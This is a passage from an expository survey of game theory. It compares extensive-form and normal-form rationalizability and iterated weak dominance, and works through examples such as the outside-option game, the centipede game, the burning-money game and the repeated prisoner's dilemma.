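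The two procedures can also take the same number of rounds and leave different strategies. In an example from Chen and Micali, player 1 gets 1 from a and 4 from b, whatever player 2 does next. After a, player 2 gets 1 from c or 2 from d. After b, player 2 gets 3 from either e or f. One round of extensive-form elimination removes a and both of player 2's plans that include c. One round of normal-form elimination removes only a. Player 2 then gets 3 from every plan, so the plans that include c survive, even though player 2 never has to reply to a.

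### Ewerhart's counts for weak dominance

Ewerhart (2000), in *Chess-like games are dominance solvable in at most two steps*, proved that two rounds of eliminating weakly dominated strategies are enough to solve any finite strictly competitive game of perfect information with three possible results. A two-player game, such as chess, is strictly competitive if whenever one player prefers an outcome to another, the other player has the opposite preference. Each round removes all weakly dominated strategies from the table, and the game is solved when every remaining combination of strategies gives the same result.

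In chess, if White can force a win from the start, one round is enough, because a strategy that always wins weakly dominates every strategy that does not. The same holds for Black. Suppose instead that neither side can force a win from the start. After round one, any remaining White strategy that reaches a position from which White can force a win does win, against every continuation by Black. A strategy that could fail to win from there is removed because it is weakly dominated by one that plays the same way until that position and then forces the win.

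A Black strategy that can still lose after round one must at some point move from a position where White cannot force a win to one where White can. Every remaining White strategy that reaches that position wins, so Black would have done better to hold the draw, and round two eliminates the losing strategy. The same reasoning applies to White's blunders, so only draws remain after round two. The theorem doesn't show whether chess is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, and carrying out the two rounds would take a table far too large to build.

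By Ewerhart's general theorem, a finite zero-sum game of perfect information with *n* outcomes takes at most *n* − 1 rounds. Apt and Simon restate the theorem and extend it to some infinite games. The proof uses a lemma that *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) explains in detail. If neither player can force their best remaining outcome, two rounds remove both players' best outcomes. If one of them can, one round finishes the elimination. A game with two outcomes needs at most one round, because one of the players can always force a win. For larger *n*, if neither player can force their best outcome, two rounds leave at most *n* − 2 outcomes, which need at most *n* − 3 more rounds, so the total is at most *n* − 1.

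These counts do not carry over to extensive-form rationalizability when payoffs tie. Suppose that in a centipede game with any number of moves, whoever stops wins and the other player loses, and if nobody stops, the player with the last move loses. Repeated weak dominance needs one round, since Ann always wins by stopping at move 1, and this strategy weakly dominates her others. Extensive-form rationalizability does not remove them in round one. If Ann is certain that Bob will continue at move 2, she can also win by continuing at move 1 and stopping at move 3, so that strategy is a best reply too.

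Continuing is a mistake because Bob will stop. With three moves, round one removes only Ann's plan never to stop, which would lose at move 3. Round two then removes Bob's plan to continue, and round three removes Ann's remaining plan to continue. As in the ordinary centipede, there is one round for each move, so a thousand-move game with only two outcomes takes a thousand rounds. The tree procedure does identify the right winner. By Chen and Micali's order theorem, one can find its paths by working backwards from the end of the tree, and in a finite strictly competitive game of perfect information, working backwards always leads to the result that the players can force.

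In games without relevant ties, a weakly dominating strategy is strictly better wherever it leads to a different end point. Chen and Micali note that weak dominance and their distinguishable dominance are then the same when payoffs are generic, so the two procedures remove the same strategies. But Ewerhart's bound is much less impressive without relevant ties. In a strictly competitive game of perfect information, every end point must then be a different outcome, because the player who moves where the paths to any two end points separate must get different payoffs from them. The bound *n* − 1 is therefore the number of end points minus one. Chess can have a bound of two only because its immense number of end points share three results.

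### Random and typical games

How many rounds a typical game takes depends on what one counts as typical. Alon and colleagues examined this for tables with two players. They ranked each player's payoffs at random, with all rankings equally likely, and removed strategies that another pure strategy strictly dominates. If one player has 2 strategies and the other has *n*, the probability that repeated removal leaves a single strategy for each player is

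1 · 3 · 5 · … · (2n − 1) / (2ⁿ⁻¹ · n!),

which is 75 per cent for *n* = 2, about 35 per cent for *n* = 10 and about 11 per cent for *n* = 100. Tables of this shape never take more than three rounds. As *n* grows, almost all of those that the procedure solves take exactly three. The player with many strategies removes some, the other player then chooses between the two remaining rows, and the first player picks the best reply.

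When both players have many strategies, few games are solvable, but those that are need many rounds. Alon and colleagues simulated a million games of each size. Fewer than 5 per cent of seven-by-seven games were solvable, and solvable ten-by-ten games took more than seven rounds on average, out of a possible 18. Among all large square games, solvable or not, the typical number of rounds is zero, because the probability that round one removes anything shrinks towards zero as the game grows. It is already below 18 per cent for a random ten-by-ten game. When one player has far more strategies than the other, that player loses most of them in round one, and usually no further elimination follows. With 2 strategies against 100, about five of the hundred survive round one on average.

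These numbers do not apply to trees. When a table comes from a tree, the same end point often fills many cells, so the payoffs are far from independent. The tree procedure can also remove strategies that tie in those cells. There appears to be no comparable theorem on the typical number of rounds for random trees.

In the simplest trees, elimination takes at most two rounds. Suppose player 1 chooses among *m* moves, player 2 sees the choice and picks one of *k* replies, and all payoffs differ. Round one leaves player 2 with a single reply to each move, and round two leaves player 1 with a single move. Two rounds are enough even with 20 moves and two replies, when player 2 has over a million strategies and the general bound is 39. One round is enough only if player 1's worst payoff from some move is better than every payoff from the other moves. If all rankings of player 1's payoffs are equally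 likely, the probability of this is *m* divided by the number of ways to choose *k* of the *mk* end points. That is one third for two moves with two replies each, and about 4 per cent for three moves with three replies each.

For larger trees, there are only examples to go by:

| Game | Strategies of each player | Maximum number of rounds | Actual rounds on the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside option | 3 and 2 | 3 | 3 |
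| Perea's game | 3 and 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Reny's game | 3 and 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Centipede with four moves | 3 and 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Burning money | 4 and 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, three periods | 128 and 128 | 254 | 3 |

The number of rounds depends on how many removals must happen one after another. In the centipede game, a player's plan to continue can be eliminated only after the other player's plan to continue at the next move has been eliminated, so the removals happen one at a time. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has many more strategies, but all those that cooperate in the last period can be eliminated in the same round. The burning-money game has only two stages but takes five rounds, because player 2's reply to burning has to be settled before player 2 can interpret player 1's choice not to burn.

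## Where the two rationalizability concepts part

In the burning-money game, extensive-form rationalizability leaves fewer strategies than normal-form rationalizability. If players may hold correlated beliefs, it never leaves more, in any round of elimination in any game.

### Why the tree never keeps more

Let Rᵢ(n) be the set of player *i*'s strategies that survive *n* rounds on the tree, and let Nᵢ(n) be the set that survive *n* rounds in the table. Both sequences start from the full set of strategies. Suppose Rⱼ(n − 1) ⊆ Nⱼ(n − 1) for every player *j*, and let *s* be a strategy in Rᵢ(n). To show that *s* is also in Nᵢ(n), we need a single belief that gives probability 1 to the opponents' strategies that survive *n* − 1 rounds in the table and makes *s* a best reply in the table.

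If player *i* moves at the start of the game, the belief held there also justifies *s* in the table. Every combination of opponents' strategies reaches the starting point, so condition (a) of the definition restricts this belief to strategies that survive round *n* − 1 in the tree, which also survive in the table. Every strategy of player *i* reaches the starting point too, so *s*, as a best reply there, does at least as well under this belief as any other strategy in the table.

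The definition gives no initial belief to a player who moves only later, as Bob does in the outside-option game. For such a player *i*, let *t* be any combination of opponents' strategies that survived round *n* − 1 on the tree. Until player *i* first acts, *t* alone determines play. If the game ends before then, every strategy gives player *i* the same payoff against *t*, so *s* is a best reply for a player who is certain of *t*. Otherwise play reaches some information set *h* where player *i* acts for the first time. The belief at *h* gives probability 1 to surviving combinations that reach *h*, and each of them does so whatever player *i* plans. The payoffs that player *i* compares at *h* are therefore those in the table, and *s* is a best reply to the belief at *h*.

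The proof uses the fact that anyone certain of an event is also certain of every larger event containing it. Strong belief lacks this property, as Brandenburger and colleagues point out. Suppose Bob sees Ann go in and becomes certain that she will choose D. He can still strongly believe that she plays Out, because her entry contradicts that hypothesis and leaves him free to believe anything. But he cannot strongly believe that she plays either Out or In-U, because her entry is consistent with that hypothesis and he would have to expect U, so the looser hypothesis restricts him more. An extra assumption about players' beliefs can therefore change a reply off the path without narrowing it, as in the example with the sender and the receiver. The comparison with the table avoids this difficulty because it uses only the belief at a player's first move.

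Extensive-form and normal-form rationalizability can differ only if some information set rules out some of the opponents' strategies. Otherwise, every combination of the opponents' strategies reaches every information set, so each player keeps one belief throughout, and a plan that is optimal at the first move remains optimal afterwards. The two concepts then agree in every round of elimination, even if not all moves are simultaneous.

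### The outside-option game as a table

Bob's information set in the outside-option game rules out Ann's strategy of staying out. The table of the game is as follows, with Ann's payoff first:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| **In-U** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **In-D** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

Bob's payoff of 1 after Out is arbitrary, but it must be the same in both columns because the game ends before he acts.

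Round one removes only In-D, as it does on the tree.

In round two of the table procedure, Bob can be certain that Ann will stay out. Both of his strategies then give him a payoff of 1, so R is still a best reply. Since Bob loses no strategy, neither does Ann, and the procedure stops with Out and In-U for Ann and L and R for Bob. On the tree, Bob must expect U if Ann enters, so the procedure eliminates R in round two and Out in round three.

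Normal-form rationalizability therefore allows Ann to stay out and get 3. It even allows both players to get nothing, which happens if Ann goes in, confident that Bob will choose L, when Bob has planned R, certain that she would stay out.

If Bob instead has to choose L or R without learning whether Ann has gone in, and his choice makes no difference when she has stayed out, the table is unchanged. But all of Ann's strategies now reach Bob's information set, so in round two he may give probability 1 to Out, and R survives. The extensive-form procedure then stops after removing In-D, as the table procedure does.

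Learning that Ann has entered can matter to a rational Bob only if he was certain that she would stay out. His choice affects his payoff only if she enters, so if he gives her entry any positive probability, however small, he ranks L and R the same way before and after he learns of it. After round one he must believe that she plays Out or In-U, so in that case he prefers L in both versions. If he was certain that she would stay out, her entry in the original game forces him to give up that belief and find an explanation. In the version with hidden entry, he never has to give it up, so only an added requirement of caution would remove R.

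### The twice-repeated prisoner's dilemma

In a repeated game, the table procedure may leave every path of play possible. One example is a prisoner's dilemma played twice, where the players see each other's first choice before making the second and add up their payoffs. In each round, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0.

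A strategy names an opening move, a reply to an opponent who cooperated and a reply to an opponent who defected, so each player has eight. To "copy" is to do in period two what the opponent did in period one. The entries below are the total payoffs of the player who uses the strategy on the left:

| | Against "always defect" | Against "defect, then copy" | Against "cooperate, then copy" |
|---|---|---|---|
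| **Always defect** | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| **Defect, then copy** | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| **Cooperate, then copy** | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| **Cooperate, then defect** | 1 | 5 | 8 |

A chain of beliefs makes "cooperate, then copy" rationalizable in the table. It has three links:

- "Always defect" is a best reply to itself, because nobody can get more than 1 per period from an opponent who never cooperates.
- "Defect, then copy" is also a best reply to "always defect". It gets 1 in the first period, copies the opponent's defection and gets 1 again. It would cooperate only after a cooperative opening, which the player considers impossible.
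- "Cooperate, then copy" is a best reply to "defect, then copy". A player who opens with defection gets 1, and then at most 1 more, because the opponent copies the defection. A player who opens with cooperation gets 0, but the opponent then cooperates and the player can defect for 5. "Cooperate, then copy" does this, since the move it copies is the opponent's opening defection.

Each strategy in the chain is a best reply to a strategy in the chain, so all of them survive every round. If both players adopt "cooperate, then copy", they cooperate in both periods and get 6 each. Each was certain that the other would open with defection, but after seeing cooperation still cooperates in the second period as planned, although defecting would give 5 instead of 3. The table procedure does not rule out this mistake because, like the incumbent's empty threat in the entry game, it concerns a situation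 to which the player's only belief gives probability zero.

The table procedure removes only the two strategies that cooperate in period two whatever the opponent has done, because defecting there instead always gives a payoff at least 1 higher. It stops after that one round, since each of the other six strategies is a best reply to one of the six. For example, "cooperate, then defect" gets 8 against "cooperate, then copy", the highest payoff possible against that strategy, and so does the strategy that cooperates and then does the opposite of what the opponent did. The strategy that defects and then does the opposite gets 6 against "cooperate, then defect", which is also the highest possible. Whatever happens in period one, each player has a surviving strategy that cooperates next and another that defects, so all sixteen paths of the game remain possible.

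Extensive-form rationalizability eliminates cooperation one period at a time, starting with the last. The first round of elimination leaves "always defect" and "cooperate, then defect", which is a best reply for a player who expects the opponent to play "cooperate, then copy". The second round leaves only "always defect", and each player gets 2.

In every Nash equilibrium of this game, both players defect in both periods. If their expectations are correct, both defect in period two, because a player who cooperated there could gain by defecting. A player who cooperates in period one could then gain at least 1 immediately by defecting instead, and still get at least 1 in period two by defecting again. The cooperative paths in the table therefore require at least one player to have wrong expectations about the other. The tree procedure excludes these paths without assuming that expectations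 are correct.

Battigalli counts the absence of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma among the unintuitive predictions of extensive-form rationalizability, and notes that conventional equilibrium theories share it. But the table procedure explains cooperation no better. It allows two players to cooperate in the last period only because neither planned for the situation in which they do so, and it also allows them to defect throughout or to alternate.

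### Two sources of the difference

The prisoner's dilemma and the outside-option game separate the concepts for different reasons. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating in the last period is a mistake under any belief about the opponent, so a player who checks a plan at each information set will reject any plan that includes it. In the outside-option game, Bob's R is a best reply to the belief that Ann will choose D, so ruling it out requires restricting what he may believe after her surprising entry.

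A game from Schipper is a similar case to the prisoner's dilemma. Rowena's opening move determines whether Colin has two actions or three in the simultaneous game that follows. The third action, M, is better for him than the other two whenever it is available. Four of his six strategies choose a different action when M is available, and the first round of extensive-form rationalizability removes all four. None of them is strictly dominated in the normal form.

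Initial rationalizability, which restricts only the beliefs held at the start, helps to tell these cases apart. Battigalli (2003), in *Rationalizability in infinite, dynamic games with incomplete information*, calls it weak rationalizability. He characterizes it by common certainty of rationality at the beginning of the game and shows that strong rationalizability refines it. The strategies that survive under each concept are:

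| Game | Normal form | Initial rationalizability | Extensive form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry game | Every strategy | In; accommodate | In; accommodate |
| Prisoner's dilemma, two periods | Six of eight for each player | Always defect | Always defect |
| Outside option | Out and In-U; L and R | Out and In-U; L and R | In-U; L |
| Outside option, entry hidden | Out and In-U; L and R | Out and In-U; L and R | Out and In-U; L and R |
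| Burning money | All but "burn, D"; every strategy | All but "burn, D"; every strategy | "Keep, U"; LL |

In the entry game and the prisoner's dilemma, initial rationalizability already gives the same answer as extensive-form rationalizability. A reader can therefore reject the normal-form answer in these games without accepting what extensive-form rationalizability assumes about players who see an unexpected move. In the outside-option and burning-money games, the case for the sharper extensive-form predictions depends entirely on how Bob or player 2 ought to interpret such a move.

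### Which changes to a tree leave the solution alone

Since the payoff table omits something that affects the solution, one would like to know how much of the tree has to be put back. In 1952 Thompson listed four ways of redrawing a game tree and proved that they connect exactly those finite games that share a reduced normal form, the table in which strategies with identical payoffs for everybody appear only once. The four are:

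- interchanging the order of two moves when the second player does not see the first player's choice;
- merging two consecutive choices of one player into a single choice, if the player learns nothing in between;
- adding a superfluous move, which has no effect on anyone's payoff;
- changing what players remember about their own earlier moves.

*Behavioral Equivalence of Extensive Game Structures* (Battigalli, Leonetti and Maccheroni, 2019) describes two revisions of this list. Elmes and Reny pointed out that the last operation can destroy perfect recall, and proved a version of the theorem that replaces that operation with a modified rule for superfluous moves. Kohlberg and Mertens extended the list to games with chance moves and argued that none of the operations affects a game's strategic features.

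Adding a superfluous move turns the outside-option game into the version with hidden entry. After Ann stays out, Bob now has a move at which L and R lead to the same payoffs. This position belongs to his existing information set, so he can no longer tell whether she went in. The two games are equivalent under Thompson's theorem, but extensive-form rationalizability gives them different solutions.

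Interchanging and merging moves, on the other hand, never change the extensive-form solution. The test for conditional dominance compares strategies on one part of the table for each information set, and interchanging two moves does not change which strategies reach which information set. Merging two choices of one player removes the later of two information sets. Because the player learned nothing between them, the same combinations of opponents' strategies reach both, so any strategy dominated at the later one is also dominated at the earlier one. Each round therefore removes the same strategies from both trees. For example, if Ann chooses at once among Out, In-U and In-D, the solution is still In-U and L.

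Battigalli and his co-authors prove that interchanging and merging moves can turn one tree into another exactly when the same strategies lead to the same paths in both, apart from differences of labelling. (Their version of interchanging can also make two moves simultaneous.) Extensive-form rationalizability can therefore be worked out from a table that shows which end point each combination of strategies leads to, together with the payoffs at each end point. In the original outside-option game, both cells in Ann's Out row contain the same end point, so the game has five end points. When entry is hidden, the row contains two different end points with the same payoffs, so the game has six. A table showing only payoffs is the same for both games.

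Distinguishable dominance, which Chen and Micali use to prove order independence, also depends on whether Bob observes Ann's entry. In the original game, L and R lead to the same path if Ann stays out, so only her going in distinguishes them. When her entry is hidden, Out distinguishes them too, but Bob gets the same payoff from both if she stays out, so L does not dominate R.

Liu (2019), in *Compactification of Extensive Game Structures and Backward Dominance Procedure*, notes that the optimal strategies under several solution concepts that look only towards the future change with the order of the information sets. Extensive-form rationalizability is more robust because it treats past and future alike. In Perea's game, for example, player 1 chooses between c and d while player 2 replies, so Perea's backward procedure deletes d from player 2's list once g is gone, and player 2 chooses e.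 If we merge player 1's two moves into one choice among b, ac and ad, the whole decision lies in player 2's past. The backward procedure then deletes neither ac nor ad from player 2's list, and both e and f survive. The extensive-form procedure ends with b and f on both trees.

Interchanging moves can even leave two information sets each partly before and partly after the other. Liu shows that the order in which the backward procedure deletes strategies is then undefined, and she proposes a restricted form of interchanging that avoids the problem. She also rejects Kohlberg and Mertens's view that such transformations are "irrelevant for correct decision-makings", because she considers chronological order part of the nature of a dynamic situation.

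The opposing argument has some force. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, in *Reduced Normal Forms Are Not Extensive Forms*, describe Thompson's operations as different framings of one problem, and a theory of rational choice should presumably not depend on framing. They also support the table by citing van Damme's result on proper equilibrium, which is defined on the table alone and allows for small mistakes, with those that lose more payoff being much rarer. He showed that a proper equilibrium induces optimal behaviour at every information set in every tree with that table. The framing argument seems right for interchanging and merging moves, and extensive-form rationalizability is consistent with it there. It is much less convincing for a superfluous move that joins an existing information set, because that operation removes information a player had.

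### Recovering information sets from the table

Another approach is to look for the structure of the extensive form within the normal form. *Extensive Form Reasoning in Normal Form Games* (Swinkels, Mailath and Samuelson, 1993) observes that a player's decision at an information set is independent of what the player would do elsewhere, and that the normal-form payoffs reflect this independence. A set of one player's strategies and a set of the opponents' strategy combinations form a normal-form information set if, for any two strategies *r* and *s* in the first set, that set also contains a strategy that gives every player the same payoffs as *r* against the combinations in the second set and the same payoffs as *s* against all others.

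In the outside-option table, L and R together with In-U and In-D satisfy this definition. The two columns have equal payoffs in the Out row, so Bob's choice between L and R matters only if Ann goes in. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two players' sets of four strategies that open with cooperation together also qualify, since a player can combine any reply to cooperation with any reply to defection. Swinkels and colleagues use such sets to construct counterparts of subgame perfection, sequential equilibrium and forward induction in the reduced normal form.

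Shimoji and Watson's more general test builds on the same idea by applying conditional dominance to every normal-form information set. In the outside-option table, it removes In-D, then R because L gives Bob a higher payoff against In-U, and then Out. This is the extensive-form solution of the original game, but the test gives the same result for the version with hidden entry, where Bob never learns of the entry that would lead him to expect In-U. In effect, it treats players as if they had whatever information some tree with the same table would give them.

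The test depends on exact ties. Suppose that in the version with hidden entry Bob gets 1.01 instead of 1 when Ann stays out and he chooses R. The two columns then differ in the Out row, the normal-form information set disappears, and R survives. No such change is possible in the original game, because Out leads to a single end point there. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger stress that a payoff table does not show whether a tie comes from the structure of the tree or from a coincidence in the players' preferences.

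They also show that recording end points in place of payoffs does not fully solve the problem. Their example is a centipede with three moves, in which player 1 moves first and third. The reduced table has three rows for player 1 and two columns for player 2:

| | Stop | Continue |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop at once** | End 1 | End 1 |
| **Continue, then stop** | End 2 | End 3 |
| **Continue twice** | End 2 | End 4 |

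No tree has this as its unreduced table. Each player can have only one information set, because two with at least two actions each would give that player at least four strategies, more than the table has. If player 1 moved first, two rows would each contain a single end point, but only one does. If player 2 moved first, one column would contain a single end point, but neither does. Hiding player 1's choice from player 2 does not help, because it would split End 2 into two end points.

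This is a problem for anyone trying to rebuild a tree from the reduced table without knowing how it was reduced. It matters little for extensive-form rationalizability, which treats two plans as one strategy if they differ only at points that the plans themselves prevent from being reached. The centipede has this reduced table, and by the theorem of Battigalli and his co-authors, any other tree with the same table can differ from it only by interchanging and merging moves.

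A payoff table can also contain normal-form information sets that do not all fit into one tree. *Normal Form Structures in Extensive Form Games* (Swinkels, Mailath and Samuelson, 1994) defines a tree as representing a table if, at every normal-form information set, the player makes the corresponding choice knowing that the opponents have chosen from the relevant subset. The paper gives an algorithm that finds such a tree whenever one exists. According to the working-paper version, some tables have no such tree.

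A simple case is a contract that takes effect only if two parties sign it. Each gets 1 if both sign and 0 otherwise. A party's signature matters only if the other signs, so each can decide as if the other had already signed. But no order of signing lets both parties know that the other has signed when they decide, because each would have to sign after the other.

If the test uses both normal-form information sets, it removes refusal for both parties in round one. If the parties decide simultaneously, extensive-form rationalizability removes nothing, because a party who is certain that the other will refuse loses nothing by refusing too. If one party signs first and the other sees it, extensive-form rationalizability removes the second party's refusal in round one and the first party's in round two.

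## Comparison with iterated weak dominance

Shimoji and Watson's general test must first find the normal-form information sets in a table. Iterated weak dominance does not need them, and in many games it still gives the same result as the tree procedure. Each round removes, for all players at once, every strategy weakly dominated by a pure or mixed strategy in the remaining table. Removing them all at once matters because the result can depend on the order of removal.

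In the outside-option game, iterated weak dominance removes In-D, R and Out in the same three rounds as extensive-form rationalizability. The two procedures also agree in all five rounds of the burning-money game.

### How the table imitates the tree

Suppose that *t* does better than *s* at an information set *h* against every combination of opponents' strategies that allows *h* to be reached. Then the strategy that copies *t* from *h* onwards and *s* everywhere else weakly dominates *s* in the normal form. The same construction links conditional and distinguishable dominance. A mistake at one information set therefore makes a strategy weakly dominated, because the player can correct it there without changing anything elsewhere.

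In later rounds, the corrected strategy may already have been removed, so Battigalli argues from beliefs instead. If nothing weakly dominates *s* among the strategies left after *n* rounds of the tree procedure, then *s* is a best reply to some belief that gives every remaining combination of opponents' strategies a positive probability. Such a belief gives positive probability to every information set that these combinations reach, so Bayes' rule applies at all of them, *s* remains a best reply after each update, and it survives round *n* + 1. The tree procedure therefore removes only strategies that are weakly dominated at that stage.

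The converse fails in general, but it holds for dominance by a pure strategy in games without relevant ties, where players who can change the end point always change their own payoff by doing so. Suppose that *t* weakly dominates *s*, and let *h* be an information set that the remaining strategies reach and where *s* and *t* first choose different actions. Against every combination of opponents' strategies that reaches *h*, *s* and *t* lead to different end points, and *t* gives a strictly higher payoff, so *s* is strictly dominated at *h*.

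The outside-option game with hidden entry has a relevant tie, since Bob gets the same payoff at the two end points that follow Out. Weak dominance removes R in this game too, but the tree procedure keeps it. The envelope version of the entry game has a similar tie.

Bicchieri and Schulte (1996) proved in *Common Reasoning About Admissibility* that, in a finite game with perfect recall, no pure strategy weakly dominates a given strategy in the normal-form table exactly when none does so at any information set the given strategy reaches. They also proved that repeating either test leaves the same strategies. Schipper credits Brandenburger and Friedenberg with a 2011 proof that the two tests also agree after every round when mixed strategies may dominate.

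Bicchieri and Schulte's result requires perfect recall. In one of their examples, a player can choose L and get 1, or choose R and then choose between L and R again without remembering the first choice. The second time, L gives 0 and R gives 1. L looks worse than R at this information set because the player might be making the second choice, but a player who plans L never reaches the second choice, so L and R both give 1 in the normal form.

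### Battigalli's theorem and the Gul and Reny game

In games without relevant ties, the tree procedure removes every strategy that a pure strategy weakly dominates. Any other strategy it removes is weakly dominated by a mixed strategy. If allowing domination by mixed strategies removes no additional strategies, all three procedures give the same result.

Battigalli proves that allowing dominance by mixed strategies rules out no additional strategies in the first round of elimination in a game of perfect information. Roughly, what the opponents would do after one move does not restrict what they would do after another. A belief can therefore combine the replies most favorable to *s* with the replies least favorable to each alternative, so averaging several alternatives does not help to dominate *s*.

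Later rounds are different, as Faruk Gul and Phil Reny showed Battigalli with an example that exposed a mistake in an earlier version of his paper. The following game has the same structure, with payoffs chosen here. Player 1 can take 2 at once or go in. If player 1 goes in, player 2 can stop, which gives player 1 nothing and player 2 a payoff of 2, or choose *a* or *b*. Player 1 then plays safe or takes a risk. After a risk, player 3 decides whether player 1 gets 4 or 0, and always prefers to give 0. The payoffs of players 1 and 2 are:

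| | Player 1 plays safe | Player 1 takes a risk |
|---|---|---|
| **After *a*** | 1, 0 | 4 or 0, 5 |
| **After *b*** | 1, 1 | 4 or 0, 6 |

Round one removes player 1's plan to go in and play safe after both *a* and *b*, because that plan can never yield more than 1. It also removes every strategy of player 3 that could ever give player 1 the payoff of 4. Player 1's other plans survive, since each involves a risk somewhere and might yield 4.

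In round two, neither *a* nor *b* alone dominates stopping, which gives player 2 a payoff of 2. Choosing *a* gives 0 if player 1 planned to play safe after *a*, and choosing *b* gives 1 if player 1 planned to play safe after *b*. But no remaining plan has player 1 playing safe after both, so an even lottery between *a* and *b* gives at least 3 whenever player 1 goes in, and it weakly dominates stopping.

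In this round, the tree procedure also removes stopping at player 2's information set. Removal by pure strategies never removes stopping. In the same round, this procedure removes all of player 1's plans to go in, because player 3 will give 0, and after that player 2's choice no longer affects anything.

This happens because the tree and the table no longer match after round one. Player 1 can still play safe after *a* and can still play safe after *b*, so the trimmed tree contains both actions. A game on that tree would allow a plan that combines them, but the table no longer contains that plan. In the table, what player 1 would do after *a* now restricts what player 1 would do after *b*, which cannot happen in the table of a game of perfect information.

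Battigalli calls a tree one with iterated perfect information if this mismatch never arises, whatever the payoffs. After every round, the remaining strategies must allow each player every combination of the actions left in the trimmed tree, apart from duplicates. He also gives a test that uses only the shape of the tree. For any two decision points of the same player on different paths, at least one of these must hold:

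- the player has no move at or before the point where the paths separate;
- the player's own move separates the paths;
- after at least one of the two points, nobody else moves.

Player 1's two later decisions fail all three conditions because player 1 has already moved by going in, player 2's choice separates the paths, and player 3 moves after both. Centipede games pass the test, and so does every game of perfect information in which nobody moves twice on the same path.

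Battigalli's Theorem 3 states that in games without relevant ties whose trees have iterated perfect information, extensive-form rationalizability and both forms of weak dominance leave the same strategies after every round. Removal by pure strategies uses only each player's ranking of the end points, so attitudes to risk do not affect the solution of such games. They do affect it in the game above, where raising player 2's payoff for stopping from 2 to 4 changes no ranking but lets stopping survive round two on the tree, because no lottery between *a* and *b* can then guarantee more. In perfect-information games without relevant ties that fail Battigalli's test, the procedures can leave different strategies but still end on the same path.

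### Ties and exact averages

Chen and Micali give a small game in which payoff ties lead the procedures to different results. Player 1 chooses *a* or *b*, and player 2 sees the choice and replies. After *b*, player 1 gets 1 whatever the reply. After *a*, player 1 gets 1 from one reply and 0 from the other. Player 2 always gets 0.

Extensive-form rationalizability removes nothing here, because player 2 is always indifferent and player 1 has no reason to avoid *a* if certain of the good reply. Iterated weak dominance removes *a* in the first round. Player 1 can therefore end up with 0 under extensive-form rationalizability but is guaranteed 1 under iterated weak dominance.

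In this game, the payoffs that survive iterated weak dominance are among those that survive extensive-form rationalizability. Chen and Micali prove that this always holds for nice weak dominance, a restricted form of weak dominance that Marx and Swinkels introduced in 1997. A strategy *s* is nicely weakly dominated if some pure or mixed strategy gives the player a higher payoff than *s* against at least one remaining combination of opponents' strategies, and against every other one either does the same or gives all players the same payoffs as *s*.

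Their proof uses distinguishable dominance, which compares two strategies only where they lead to different paths. Two strategies that lead to the same path give everyone the same payoffs, so every distinguishably dominated strategy is also nicely weakly dominated. The rounds of the tree procedure can therefore serve as the first rounds of repeated removal of nicely weakly dominated strategies, and later rounds may remove more. Marx and Swinkels had shown that all orders of this removal end with the same payoffs, so those payoffs must be among the ones left by the tree procedure.

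The result also holds for ordinary weak dominance in games where weak dominance is always nice. Marx and Swinkels's condition for this is, roughly, that whenever a player is indifferent between two of their own strategies, so is every other player. Chen and Micali add that Brandenburger and Friedenberg showed that, under a stronger condition called "no relevant convexities", removing all weakly dominated strategies in each round leaves exactly the extensive-form rationalizable strategies.

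A convexity is a weighted average, and an exact average can have the same effect as a tie. Suppose that two players move simultaneously and the row player's payoffs are:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| **Middle** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 2 | 0 |

No two payoffs in a column are equal. An even lottery between Top and Bottom pays 1, 1 and 1.5 against Left, Centre and Right, so it weakly dominates Middle, which always pays 1. But Middle is a best reply for a player who thinks Left and Centre are equally likely and rules out Right, so the tree procedure keeps it. The two procedures disagree only when Middle pays exactly 1, since both would keep it if it always paid 1.1 and remove it if it always paid 0.9.

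Shimoji (2003), in *On the equivalence of weak dominance and sequential best response*, likewise looks for the conditions under which a strategy is weakly dominated exactly when it is not a sequential best response. When payoffs have no ties, the choice between the two procedures is mostly a matter of convenience. But ties are common in economic models, where a buyer or a voter may get the same payoff at many end points.

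### Prudent rationalizability

Iterated weak dominance can be read as a theory of cautious players as well as a mechanical test on a payoff table. *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2021) defines a cautious version of extensive-form rationalizability. Pearce had tried to define one in 1984 but was not satisfied with it.

In each round, a strategy survives prudent rationalizability if it survived the previous round and is a best reply to a conditional belief system in which players rule out none of their opponents' surviving strategies. At every information set that the opponents' latest surviving strategies reach, the belief must give positive probability to every surviving combination of opponents' strategies that reaches it, and zero probability to all others. Extensive-form rationalizability, by contrast, lets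 players assign zero probability to some of these surviving combinations.

Heifetz and his co-authors developed the concept for games with unawareness, in which a player may not have thought of some of the available actions. Under extensive-form rationalizability, a player may tell an opponent about an action that would hurt the player badly, because the player feels sure the opponent won't take it. A cautious player would not reveal such an action.

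They also apply it to disclosure games, in which someone with verifiable information chooses how much of it to reveal. The usual argument is that a seller with the best product will prove its quality, so buyers will think less of silent sellers, which leads the seller with the next best product to prove its quality too, and so on until all the information is revealed. Prudent rationalizability reproduces this argument round by round when everyone is aware of everything, but the argument can fail when some players are not.

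Without unawareness, prudent rationalizability and iterated weak dominance leave the same strategies after every round. This is because a strategy is weakly undominated exactly when it is a best reply to some belief that gives positive probability to every strategy the opponents might still play. Opponents who play surviving strategies never contradict such a belief, so a single belief held at the start justifies the strategy wherever surviving strategies can lead.

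Prudent rationalizability therefore depends only on the payoff table, even though its definition uses the game tree. In the envelope game, a prudent incumbent must assign positive probability to entry, so it writes "accommodate", the same choice an incumbent makes after seeing the entrant arrive.

### Caution with infinitesimal probabilities

The definition by Heifetz and his co-authors deletes strategies, as Pearce's does. In round one, a player's belief must give positive probability to the strategies that this round removes, but in round two it must give them probability zero. A belief that justifies a strategy in round two therefore could not have justified it in round one, which makes it hard to see the rounds as one person's reasoning becoming more sophisticated.

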